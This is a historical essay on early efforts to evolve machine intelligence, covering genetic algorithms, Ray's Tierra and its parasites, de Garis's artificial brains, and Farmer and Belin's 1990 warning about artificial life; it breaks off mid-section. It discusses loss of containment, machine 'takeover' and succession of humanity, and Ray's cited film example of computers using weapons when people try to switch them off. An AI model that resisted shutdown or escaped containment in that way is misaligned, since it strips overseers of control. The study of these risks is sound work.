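# Early advocates of evolving artificial brains and their views on its dangers

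## How a program or a brain can be evolved, and what control that gives up

In the 1990s a few researchers tried to evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, used special hardware to evolve small neural circuits that he meant to assemble into an artificial brain. He forecast a war over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. Thomas Ray, an American biologist, wrote programs that copied themselves with errors inside a simulated computer. He proposed letting their descendants evolve across thousands of machines on the internet, and he maintained that the programs could not escape the simulation. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin had already published a warning about artificial life in 1990.

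De Garis and Ray were both willing to give up some of the control a designer ordinarily has, because evolution might produce a working system that nobody knew how to design. How much control people give up, and what kind, depends on how the evolution works.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes, keeps those that do better and repeats. The usual kind is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland of the University of Michigan invented in the 1960s. Mitchell (1995) describes the method in *Genetic Algorithms*. The experimenter first writes each candidate as a string, usually of ones and zeros, which can stand for almost anything. If two bits encode one move of a robot (forward, backward, left or right), then 200 bits encode a route of 100 moves. The experimenter also supplies a fitness function, the score that decides which candidates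 reproduce. For the robot, the score could be higher the closer it finishes to the exit.

The program starts with random strings of bits and scores each one. It then picks pairs of parents at random, favoring those with higher scores. It usually cuts both parents at the same point and swaps their tails to make two offspring (crossover). Very occasionally, it flips a bit (mutation). The offspring replace the old population and the process repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations.

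Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, follows four strings of eight bits through one turn of this loop. A string's fitness is the number of ones it contains, so the best possible string is 11111111. The expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. The average starts at 3, so 11101110, with six ones, should be a parent twice on average. In Mitchell's run, random selection picks it twice, picks 00110100 and 00100000 once each, and never picks 00000110. One pair of parents swaps all the bits after the first, the other pair is copied unchanged, and mutation then flips one bit in each of two of the four offspring.

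On a second turn, the random draw might pair 10110000 with 01101110 and swap their bits after the fourth. The other two parents are both 01101110, so their two offspring are also 01101110. No mutation occurs.

| Start | Ones | After one generation | Ones | After two generations | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 | 10111110 | 6 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 | 01100000 | 2 |
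| 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | | 4.5 |

The average climbs even though the first generation loses its best string by bad luck. The string 10111110, which nobody wrote, came from two mediocre parents that each had a good half. The example also shows why mutation is needed, since all four starting strings end in 0 and swapping tails could never put a 1 in the last place. Real runs use populations and string lengths of 50 to 1,000, but the loop is the same.

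### Selection with and without a score

In the example a person decides what counts as doing better. This gives the person a good deal of control, but less than it seems, because programs can evolve to score well on the chosen measure without quite having the skill it was meant to capture. Mitchell recounts an experiment by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who evolved strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Axelrod scored each strategy by its average result against eight fixed opponents that people had written. The algorithm often found strategies that scored well above Tit for Tat, the simple reciprocating strategy that had won his earlier tournaments. They did so by exploiting weaknesses of those eight opponents, and Mitchell cautions that they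 might do badly against others.

He then let the strategies play one another, so the standard for success changed as the population did. Uncooperative strategies did well at first, but after some 10 to 20 generations, strategies that rewarded cooperation and punished defection began to spread.

Natural selection in a computer uses no score. A digital organism is a self-copying program that mutates and competes with others for memory and processor time. Programs become more common only by copying themselves more successfully. Ray built a system of such programs called Tierra and gives the ability to replicate as its only clearly defined criterion of fitness (Ray, 1996).

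In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) argued for giving up the score because he wanted software that nobody had yet thought of. He likened genetic algorithms to the breeding of plants and animals. Breeders can turn poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but they could not breed algae into corn. If they knew only algae, they could not imagine corn, and even with a complete description of corn, they would not know the steps that lead there. Evolution did get from algae to corn without a breeder.

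In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew the same contrast in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but hard to use in governance until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a mixed case, in which people keep control of the fitness function because they decide which systems receive computing resources, while the programs determine what their successors are like.

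### Networks, grids, chips and simulated computers

A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own signal when the sum passes a threshold, so the network's behaviour depends on how its units connect. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes a version in which an incoming signal can either add to the sum or subtract from it.

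De Garis grew networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that all follow the same rule. The rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. De Garis's *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996) includes a rule table in which one entry changes a cell from state 1 to state 5 when a neighbouring signal cell is in state 5. Steps like this move a signal along a trail of cells. When the signal reaches the end, it makes the trail lengthen, turn or fork, and the finished trails form the network's wiring. The genetic algorithm evolves the sequence of growth signals.

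A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit layout the user can change by loading new data into it. If an evolutionary algorithm supplies the data, the result is evolvable hardware. Ray instead used a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose programs are only data to the real computer underneath. He compared running his organisms directly on a real machine to running a Mac program on an IBM PC.

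### Why evolution appealed around 1990

Early researchers in artificial intelligence had expected to write the rules of intelligence by hand. By the mid-1990s, Mitchell reports, many of them believed the rules were too complex for that. Danny Hillis, who began building the first massively parallel computer in the 1980s, described a practical problem, quoted in Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*: "The more knowledge you gave them, the slower computers got." He added that people get faster. Evolution was proof that another way existed. Ray pointed out in 1995, when programmers had yet to match the full abilities of an insect, that natural selection had produced the nervous systems of primates without an intelligent supervisor.

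De Garis argued for evolution because he expected molecular engineering to yield systems with a trillion trillion parts, which no one could design. A genetic algorithm selects candidates only by their scores, so their inner complexity makes no difference as long as the scores keep rising. He called this property "complexity independence". His own results encouraged him. He had evolved networks that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate, and he reported that virtually every attempt to evolve a network had succeeded.

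Neither argument shows how long it would take to evolve a brain. Life on Earth began about 3.5 billion years ago and remained single-celled until about 600 million years ago. Ray hoped that the speed of electronics and a digital repeat of the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals appeared in a geologically short time, would speed up the process. He admitted that it was an open question whether digital evolution could reach such complexity at all, since its successes so far had mostly involved programs of under a hundred bytes. The weak spot in de Garis's argument is the phrase "so long as", because scores that rose steadily for a walking creature might stall long before anything like a mind evolved.

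### De Garis and Ray at ATR

Both men spent most of the 1990s in the Evolutionary Systems Department of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Japan. ATR's Human Information Processing Research Laboratories were in Kansai Science City, near Kyoto. A 1994 magazine article from the California Academy of Sciences describes ATR as a technology think-tank funded by the telecommunications industry. The department was new when Ray joined it in August 1993, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Thomas S. Ray*.

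De Garis and Ray came to this work from different fields. De Garis had moved from theoretical physics to artificial intelligence and taken his doctorate in Brussels. A Krasnow Institute seminar announcement, *Dr. Hugo de Garis*, credits him as the first to evolve neural networks whose signals vary over time. Ray had studied the plants of Costa Rican rain forests for fifteen years. Ray (1993), *How I created life in a virtual universe*, traces his change of field to an evening at a Go club at Harvard around 1980, when a member of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab mentioned that a computer program could copy itself.

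| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | De Garis evolves neural networks with time-varying signals |
| 3 January 1990 | Ray's self-copying program runs freely in Tierra for the first time |
| 1992 | De Garis receives his doctorate in January, moves to a laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, and begins work on evolvable hardware |
| 1993 | De Garis, now at ATR, announces a billion-neuron artificial brain for 2001; Ray joins ATR |
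| March 1995 | Ray proposes to let digital organisms evolve across the internet |
| 1996 | De Garis predicts in print that "artilects", artificial intellects far above any human, will confront humanity late in the 21st century |
| August 1998 | Ray becomes a professor at the University of Oklahoma |
| About 1999 | De Garis takes delivery of the CAM-Brain Machine, a computer built to evolve neural circuits |
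| 2000 | De Garis leaves ATR for Starlab, a research company in Brussels |
| 2001 | The ATR laboratories' project closes in February; Ray turns from digital evolution to genome research |
| 2005 | De Garis publishes *The Artilect War* |

### Four ways of losing control

"Losing control" of an evolved system can mean at least four things, and a person may fear one of them while accepting another.

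Loss of understanding means that people cannot tell how the evolved system works. De Garis and colleagues evolved a circuit that halves its input, putting out roughly 300 when given 600 and roughly 200 when given 400, but nobody can tell from a good score how the wiring does this. De Garis openly accepted this and granted that evolutionary engineering may not be good science because its products tend to be black boxes. Ray thought this loss acceptable wherever a person can judge the results. He wrote that a puppy's owner cannot check its neural circuitry but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. But Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures.

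Loss of direction means people do not choose what selection favours. In Tierra, short programs soon appeared that copied themselves using their neighbours' code. Ray had not written these parasites or asked for them.

Loss of containment means that a system acts or spreads outside the place where people meant it to stay. An example would be a digital organism that got out of its virtual machine and began copying itself on ordinary computers.

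Loss of stability means that a system acceptable at first later changes its aims or values. Tierra's programs offer a simple analogue, though they had no values. At one stage they came to reproduce only in cooperating groups of close relatives, and then "cheaters" arose that got the cooperators to copy the cheaters' code instead. The fear with an evolving mind is that a machine well disposed to people might later stop being so, or might have descendants that are not.

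Ray's account of Tierra shows why the distinction is needed. He once switched off mutation to stop the evolution, but it continued because the programs had begun to mix their code in their offspring. "I was no longer in control," he wrote. He could no longer direct the evolution or stop it by switching off mutation, but the programs were still contained in his virtual machine.

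## Farmer and Belin's 1990 warning about artificial life

Artificial life is the study of man-made systems that behave in ways characteristic of living things. The field took shape at a 1987 workshop organised by Christopher Langton of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Doyne Farmer also worked at the laboratory, and Alletta Belin practised law in nearby Santa Fe. They wrote their warning for a symposium honouring the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years.

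Farmer and Belin (1990) wrote in *Artificial Life* that people would probably design organisms that could reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. They thought this would be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings, and that its effects could exceed those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. It might be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". They published the paper in 1991 in *Artificial Life II*, a volume Farmer helped edit.

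### What counts as alive

Farmer and Belin needed a definition of life that did not depend on what an organism is made of. No single property worked, because mules are alive but cannot reproduce, and crystals and garbage dumps grow but are not alive. They settled for a list of eight properties, admitted that it was imprecise, and treated life as a matter of degree. They then applied the list to the computer viruses of their day.

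| Property of living things | Computer virus around 1990 |
|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time, whatever the material | A pattern in memory or on a disk |
| Self-reproduction, by the organism or its relatives | Copies itself to other computers |
| A stored description of itself | Its own code |
| A metabolism | Uses the host computer's electricity |
| Functional interaction with its surroundings | Detects changes in the computer and responds |
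| Parts that depend on one another | Dies if someone erases some of its instructions |
| Stability under small disturbances | Withstands slight electrical noise, but rarely a change in its code |
| A lineage able to evolve | Changes mainly when human programmers rewrite it |

The entry for metabolism is generous, since a computer uses about as much electricity running a game as running a virus. But the warning does not depend on whether a virus is alive. Self-copying programs were already spreading in 1990, and they mainly lacked the ability to evolve by themselves. In the fall of 1988, one had spread across the ARPA network, which the American defense department had built, and halted computing at many universities and national laboratories. Farmer and Belin thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve. Within a few years, virus writers produced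 programs whose code varied from copy to copy, but the variation only hid them from scanners and did not change what they did.

Researchers, meanwhile, had programs that evolved but could not spread. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues had built a system called VENUS from Core Wars, a game in which programs fight for a computer's memory. In VENUS the programs could also mutate. Each memory location received resources at a steady rate, and a program could run only if its region held enough of them. When resources were plentiful, partly random beginnings gave rise to simple organisms that copied themselves and split. These organisms could not escape into the computer's operating system because they could run only in a highly specialised environment. Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers in the field followed such a protocol. Farmer also advised Ray on confining Tierra.

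The VENUS organisms never got beyond a fairly simple level. Most other self-copying patterns of the time were so fragile that the slightest change destroyed them, and Farmer and Belin called this probably the central problem of the field. Taylor and Dorin (2020) report in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* that artificial evolutionary systems still tend to produce a burst of novelty and then level off.

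### Why they thought it unavoidable

Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge whether or not scientists studied it, because it would be profitable. They pointed to a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon, build copies of themselves and catapult metal into orbit for a space station. The study estimated that the starting equipment would weigh only 100 metric tons, after which the machines would multiply without further investment. Farmer and Belin also counted genetically engineered organisms, which already existed, as artificial life. They expected many parents to volunteer once engineers could reliably raise children's intelligence.

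Farmer and Belin made a rough calculation for computer-based life. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, so they expected it to be a million times greater in 2030 than in 1990. They estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of a trillion bits per second. By their calculation, computers would match that by about 2025. If their estimate of the brain was a thousand times too low, computers would match it only twenty years later.

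They had no such curve for software. Artificial life would need programs that learn, write other programs and add to themselves, but ordinary programs break when someone makes a small change. Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the 21st century if a few conceptual breakthroughs were enough, and much later if it took a long series of piecemeal discoveries.

So the date was uncertain even by Farmer and Belin's own account, and "unavoidable" is a strong word for something that depends on solving an unsolved problem. It is also convenient for people who want to continue the research. The literary critic Katherine Hayles has examined how artificial-life researchers, when arguing for their field, came to tell a much larger story about the future of life on Earth.

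### Evolution with a Lamarckian component

In Darwinian evolution, what a parent learns or builds up during its life does not enter its genes. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed that parents passed such changes on, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young.

Farmer and Belin observed that human culture evolves the way Lamarck wrongly thought giraffes did, by passing on acquired traits. People teach one another what they have learned, and they improve on it deliberately instead of waiting for a lucky accident. This took humanity to the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years, a very short time by the standards of biological evolution. The limit was that the human brain stayed much the same while culture changed.

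Artificial life would remove that limit, because organisms could redesign their offspring. In Farmer and Belin's version of the story, the giraffe realises that longer necks would help its young and does the genetic engineering. They expected that people would at first edit the genomes of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, much as car makers revise their blueprints. Later the organisms would edit their own genomes, getting better at it as they grew more intelligent. Farmer and Belin compared the resulting acceleration to the one that came with human culture.

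"Lamarckian" is a loose name for this process. Taylor and Dorin point out that it goes beyond inheriting acquired traits, since a species would be modifying itself on purpose. Richard Laing had shown in the 1970s that acquired traits could be inherited in a simple automaton that reproduced by inspecting its own body. The forecast of great speed depends on the further step of deliberate self-design.

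The fast evolution that Farmer and Belin feared and hoped for needs a designer, human or artificial, who understands the design quite well. Farmer and Belin describe pigs that engineers had altered to produce more growth hormone. The pigs gave better meat but had such serious health problems that they were not viable. Genes act together, so the effect of changing one is hard to foresee, and Farmer and Belin considered this the real obstacle to carbon-based artificial life. De Garis, by contrast, valued evolution because it could work where nobody understood the design.

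### War machines and successors

Farmer and Belin describe the dangers of military use most fully. Artificial organisms would be useful as battlefield robots and in satellite warfare. Governments had already found it hard to agree to dismantle their nuclear weapons. With self-reproducing weapons, even an agreement might come too late, because the machines "may be literally out of our control". A war between artificial armies would destroy the people who started it and could leave behind life forms more hostile than their makers. Farmer and Belin also warn that commercial and political pressure could keep making artificial organisms more capable until they match or surpass humans and perhaps compete with them.

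Farmer and Belin propose countering the first danger with treaties that suppress military uses before anyone develops them. Otherwise they ask for research, public attention and a preference for productive uses over weapons. Although one of them was a lawyer, they draft no rules and propose no means of verifying a treaty and no body to enforce it. The laboratory protocol for containment does not make up for these omissions, because Farmer and Belin expect artificial life to come from commerce, armies and virus writers.

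People worried about evolving machines long before computers existed. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. It called the lever, the wedge and the pulley "the earliest primordial types of mechanical life". According to Taylor and Dorin, Butler concluded that people were creating their own successors, proposed destroying all machines, and warned that it might already be too late. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he blamed the market, since people profited from making machines that "breed" better. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a learning machine that built slightly varying copies of itself, on which natural selection would act. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, find that most writers in this tradition thought the evolution of intelligent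 machines inevitable. Only Karel Čapek gave much thought to controlling the machines' reproduction. In his play *R.U.R.* (1920), humans and robots struggle over the formula for making more robots.

Farmer and Belin agreed with Butler about the economics but thought it a mistake to reject artificial life out of hand. They argued that no species has lasted forever and that humans have no reason to expect to be an exception. If people create their successors well, those successors may be wiser than they are, and to shun artificial life without deeper thought "reflects a shallow anthropocentrism". They compared the best outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which children acquire telepathy and become so enlightened that their parents, though proud, no longer know them. Farmer and Belin feared a disaster but still favoured the research, because they did not count the replacement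 of humanity as a disaster in itself and believed that artificial life would arrive in any case, so studying it was a way to influence what kind arrived.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose estimates of computing power Farmer and Belin cited, welcomed the succession more openly. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that humanity would share the world with its "artificial progeny", which he expected to take over. He argued that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer need human biology and would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. He called this a genetic takeover, a phrase he used again in the subtitle of his chapter in the first *Artificial Life* volume in 1989. He saw the machines as descendants, so he did not regard the takeover as oblivion. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted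 by Elon University, he spoke of building "robot children" suited to new conditions. He also wanted people to use their foresight to guide evolution rather than simply let it run. Farmer and Belin's welcome, however, depended on what the successors were like, and they took seriously the possibility that these would be "cold and malevolent".

### Which dangers come from evolution

Much of Farmer and Belin's argument would apply even to weapons that made perfect copies of themselves and so never evolved through mutation and selection. Governments would decide to build the war machines, and the machines would be hard to remove because they reproduce. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle later treated reproduction and evolution separately. Taylor and Dorin recount that Freitas and Merkle suggested designing self-reproducing machines that cannot evolve, for instance by leaving people in charge of the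 machines' control systems or raw materials, and recommended a legal ban on physical replicators that are not inherently safe.

Evolution matters to the claim that the survivors of a war might be worse than their makers, but it can also make a peaceful machine dangerous. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, describes how this could happen without war or malice. Very simple physical replicators, well short of intelligence, might evolve faster than living things and deprive them of matter, energy and space, as an invasive species does, but with no shared biochemistry to limit the damage. A weapons treaty would not prevent this. However, nobody has yet built a large physical machine that reproduces itself in the way NASA imagined, and Taylor and Dorin consider large evolving ones the least likely kind of replicator to appear soon.

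The remedy is the weakest part of Farmer and Belin's argument. They wrote that people will shape the "form and innate drives" of artificial organisms, at least at first, and hoped that organisms made for good purposes would turn out well. But they also predicted that these organisms would change very quickly and take control of their own genomes, and they did not explain why the original drives should last. De Garis had discussed this problem of stability in a 1989 essay.

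One possible defence is that the conscious control over the design of offspring that makes this evolution fast could also let organisms choose to preserve their drives, which blind mutation cannot do. Farmer and Belin did not argue this; they suggested only that great intelligence "might result in enlightened behavior". Even if most organisms did choose to keep their drives, any that changed them in a way that led to more offspring would tend to become more common.

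## Tierra on a single computer, and why it was confined

Farmer encountered a practical case of the danger in October 1989, when Ray, then an assistant professor at the University of Delaware, came to Los Alamos to discuss an experiment. Ray wanted to let self-copying programs evolve on an ordinary personal computer. According to *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (Levy, 1992), he planned to use an isolated machine labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port.

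### Why Langton and Farmer objected

Metal bars would do little to stop someone from carrying the organisms, through carelessness or sabotage, to one of the university's shared mainframes. From there they could infect other people's jobs and move on to the international network. Levy compares this with the network worm that a Cornell student released in 1988. The worm was a fixed program, so a method that removed one copy would remove the others, but Ray's organisms would keep changing. Each attempt to delete them would miss a few, and so would select for resistance to deletion without anyone having to program it, much as spraying with DDT left behind insects that were immune to it.

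Ray recalls that Langton, Farmer and two colleagues at Los Alamos also doubted that the experiment would work. They thought ordinary machine code, the instructions a processor carries out directly, was too "brittle" to evolve, because almost any random change breaks it. Of the group, only Rasmussen, who was running similar experiments, had full faith in the idea. Ray thought the same objection applied to genes, since nearly all mutations are useless or harmful and evolution depends on the rare exceptions.

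These two objections conflict, because if machine code is too brittle to evolve, organisms written in it cannot evolve resistance to deletion. Ray (1991) acknowledged in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that brittleness might make the danger moot.

Langton and Farmer suggested that Ray run the organisms on a virtual machine instead. This was possible in principle because Alan Turing had shown that any digital computer can imitate any other. The organisms' code would work only in the simulation, so it would be useless to anyone who copied it elsewhere. Ray could also design the virtual machine's instructions to tolerate mutation, and could move the experiment to a new computer when the old one became obsolete. He spent about two months writing the simulator and named it Tierra, Spanish for Earth.

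### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

Tierra's organisms live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, which holds 60,000 five-bit instructions. There are only 32 kinds of instruction. Ordinary machine code has far more, because many instructions contain a number, such as the address to jump to, and a random change to that number sends the program to the wrong place. Ray removed the numbers. Two of his 32 instructions do nothing when run but serve as the 0s and 1s of short labels. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, its complement. If there is none within reach, the simulated processor records an error and continues with the next instruction. Ray took the idea from molecules, which pair up by complementary shape rather than by location.

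He put a single organism into the soup, a program of 80 instructions that he had written to test the simulator. This "ancestor" copies itself as follows:

1. It finds its beginning, which carries the label 1111, and its end, which carries 1110.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It obtains a free block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying routine, which carries the label 1100 and copies the program one instruction at a time.
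5. It divides. The copy receives a simulated processor of its own, and the parent can no longer write in the copy's memory.

The parent then goes back to the third step and starts another copy. The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813. An organism can write only in its own block and the one it has obtained for its offspring, but it can read and run any other organism's code.

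A part of the system called the slicer gives each organism a short turn on the real processor. The turn's length is proportional to the organism's size raised to a power that Ray chose. With a power of one, an organism of 160 instructions gets twice as much time as one of 80, so size brings no advantage. A lower power favours short programs and a higher one favours long programs. Ray did not score the organisms, but he could influence which ones did well by choosing the power.

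Once the soup is about 80 percent full, the reaper makes room by removing the organism at the top of a queue. Newborns enter at the bottom and rise as others die above them. An organism that causes an error usually moves up a place, so faulty programs tend to die young, but even those that run without errors die eventually. The reaper frees the memory without erasing the code, which stays in the soup until something overwrites it.

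Mutation has several sources. Tierra flips a random bit in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one new 80-instruction organism in 12 to 31 has a copying error. Instructions also occasionally misfire, for instance by adding two or zero instead of one. Parasites later turned out to be another source, since their inexact copying moved pieces of code between organisms.

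### How one flipped bit made a parasite

Ray first ran Tierra on a laptop that executed 12 million Tierra instructions an hour. At that speed, the ancestor's descendants filled the soup in about two minutes. Organisms of 79 instructions soon overtook those of 80, and Levy writes that a bar then appeared on Ray's chart for organisms of only 45. This puzzled Ray, because he thought a program needed at least about 60 instructions to copy itself.

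A single flipped bit can produce such an organism. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third digit of the copying routine's label. Flipping it from 0 to 1 changes the label from 1100 to 1110, which is the label for the end of the organism. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring receives only the first 45, which don't include the copying routine.

| Step | Ancestor | Parasite |
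|---|---|---|
| Finds the label for its end | At its real end | Where the copying routine's label used to be |
| Calculates its length | 80 | 45 |
| Looks for the copying routine | Finds it in its own code | Finds it in a neighbour's code |
| Makes a copy | Of all 80 instructions | Of its own 45 instructions |

The parasite's processor runs the copying routine of a neighbouring host. That processor holds the parasite's address and length, so the routine copies the parasite. The host loses nothing directly. In *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*, Ray compared the parasite to someone reading a newspaper over another person's shoulder.

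A parasite can reproduce only if a host lies within its search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions. When parasites crowd out the hosts, more of their searches fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover and the cycle begins again, as with predators and prey.

Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted parasites. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, its descendants soon disappeared, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. According to Levy, the resistant host's code no longer keeps the organism's address and length in the processor. The host measures itself again after each copy, but a parasite running the same code loses its own address and length. A later parasite of 51 instructions could invade the resistant hosts. It matched the original parasite except that seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one.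 Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite ran this host's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the address and length in the parasite's processor with the host's own, so that the processor copied the host from then on. These "hyper-parasites" had driven the parasites to extinction by the time the system had executed around 550 million instructions, and Ray thought the defence "ironclad". But the survivors were close relatives, and some shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to complete their copying. Cheaters exploited that dependence. They were programs of only 27 instructions that lay between two cooperators and took over the processor as control passed from one to the other.

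Parasites also kept other organisms from dying out. Ray ran a soup of 20 host sizes without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions. Although he had set up a contest in copying efficiency, much of what evolved served to exploit other organisms or to avoid being exploited.

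### Shorter programs, then a standstill

The contest in efficiency produced shorter and faster programs. Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995) reports runs of 500 million instructions in which organisms that copied themselves unaided shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. The smallest copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor, which took 839. Programs shrank fastest when mutation affected about one in four individuals each generation. At higher rates, whole populations often died out. In runs that differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at different lengths, some at 22 instructions and others at 27 or 30, and running them longer did not help. A program of 30 instructions can get stuck because every small change makes it worse, even though a much better program exists.

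After 15 billion instructions, Ray found an organism that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. Human programmers use the same trick to reduce bookkeeping. Ray said that it appeared in a "mixed-up but functional style" that no sober person would use. Levy adds that Ray had studied only a small percentage of the more evolved programs. Ray's gene bank held over 29,000 kinds, too many for him to read them all.

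Ray wanted organisms to become more complex, not just shorter. When he set the slicer to ignore size, organisms stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Within another million or two, organisms 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them, and the populations stayed in that range or died. Two populations died soon after their most common organisms grew even longer. Ray had kept the mutation rate the same while the programs grew about tenfold, so few of them could still copy themselves accurately.

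In 1991 Ray stressed that such populations always broke out of their quiet periods. But by 2000 he had concluded in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis" and that individual organisms generally had not become more complex.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured an organism's complexity by how much of its code matters to its behaviour. If N programs of length L all behave alike, their complexity is L − log₃₂ N, where 32 is the number of possible instructions. So if 32²⁰ programs of 80 instructions behave alike, 20 instructions' worth of code is free to vary and the complexity is 60. Standish tested behaviour by pitting organisms from one run against each other in pairs. As the run executed six billion instructions, organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase. The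 ancestor scored about 70. An organism of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion had been executed scored about 34, so most of its extra length had no effect on its behaviour. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that another definition of behaviour would give other values.

The usual explanation, he reports, is that the organisms soon exhaust what a simple environment has to offer. Researchers working with Avida, a system modelled on Tierra, gave organisms extra processor time for completing arithmetical tasks, and complexity then rose. This result is awkward for Ray's claim that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". Tierra's organisms evolved parasitism without being scored on any task, but the sustained growth in complexity came when people supplied goals. Ray's remedy was a richer environment, a network of real computers.

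### What the confinement rests on

The real processor runs only the simulator, which reads a Tierran organism's code and works out what an imaginary computer would do with it. The organism has no instruction that refers to anything outside the soup, and Ray described Tierra as a universe "fully self-contained, within the computer". This confinement protects much better than metal bars, because it still works if someone steals the disk. It also does not depend on the organisms being simple, although in Tierra it was tested only with small ones whose evolution had stalled.

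The confinement depends on people keeping the simulator free of errors that would let an organism write outside the soup, and on nobody building the imaginary computer. If someone built a chip that ran Tierran code directly, the same files would be live programs. This is plausible, since Ray had at first treated Tierra as a trial design and compared it to the way engineers simulate a circuit before they make it in silicon.

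Ray (1993) also suggested in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* that even if evolving organisms did colonise a network, ordinary machine code was probably too brittle for them to keep evolving there, though he admitted that this "remains untested". His own experience is a reason for caution, because the Los Alamos group had also expected his instruction set to be too brittle, and it produced parasites on the first night. However, he had designed that instruction set to survive mutation, which ordinary machine code was not designed to do.

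A virtual machine also cannot prevent an organism from doing harm through a device that people let it control. Ray warned that the interests of confined organisms might conflict with human ones, and said that people should restrict the devices such organisms could operate. His example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers, without needing to escape, use the nuclear weapons they control when people try to switch them off. The original Tierra had no such devices, but its organisms did no useful work either. For working programs, Ray proposed breeding organisms for a task, then "neutering" them so that they could not reproduce and running them where nothing mutates, which would preserve the evolved programs but stop further evolution.

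A virtual machine also would not help contain self-copying robots or molecules, which would share people's space and perhaps compete for the same materials. Ray urged researchers to move such work into special containment facilities before self-replication became possible.

Ray did not share Moravec's enthusiasm for successors to humanity. He trusted the evolution that had made the rainforest more than he trusted human culture, and he wanted artificial evolution kept in cyberspace, where people could use it "without having to replace ourselves". He wrote that freely evolving artificial organisms should stay in some kind of containment facility "at least until their real potential is well understood".

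## Ray's proposal to let digital organisms evolve across the internet

An organism in Tierra gained nothing by doing more than copying itself quickly, and a program of 20 to 60 bytes could do that very well. Ray considered this a main obstacle to greater complexity and wanted a larger, more varied environment. Slack reports in *Virtual Evolution* that Ray estimated a single computer able to hold such an environment would cost $300 million. In early 1994, Ray thought of a cheaper way. "I realized that the global network is just a loosely connected parallel computer," he told Dibbell (1995), in *Viruses Are Good for You*.

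That summer Ray brought two proposals to the Fourth Conference on Artificial Life, one to preserve rain forest in Costa Rica and the other to create a "biodiversity reserve" for digital organisms on computers all over the world. Hayles reports in *Narratives of Artificial Life* that Ray saw the two as complementary. ATR published the digital proposal in March 1995.

### A second Cambrian explosion

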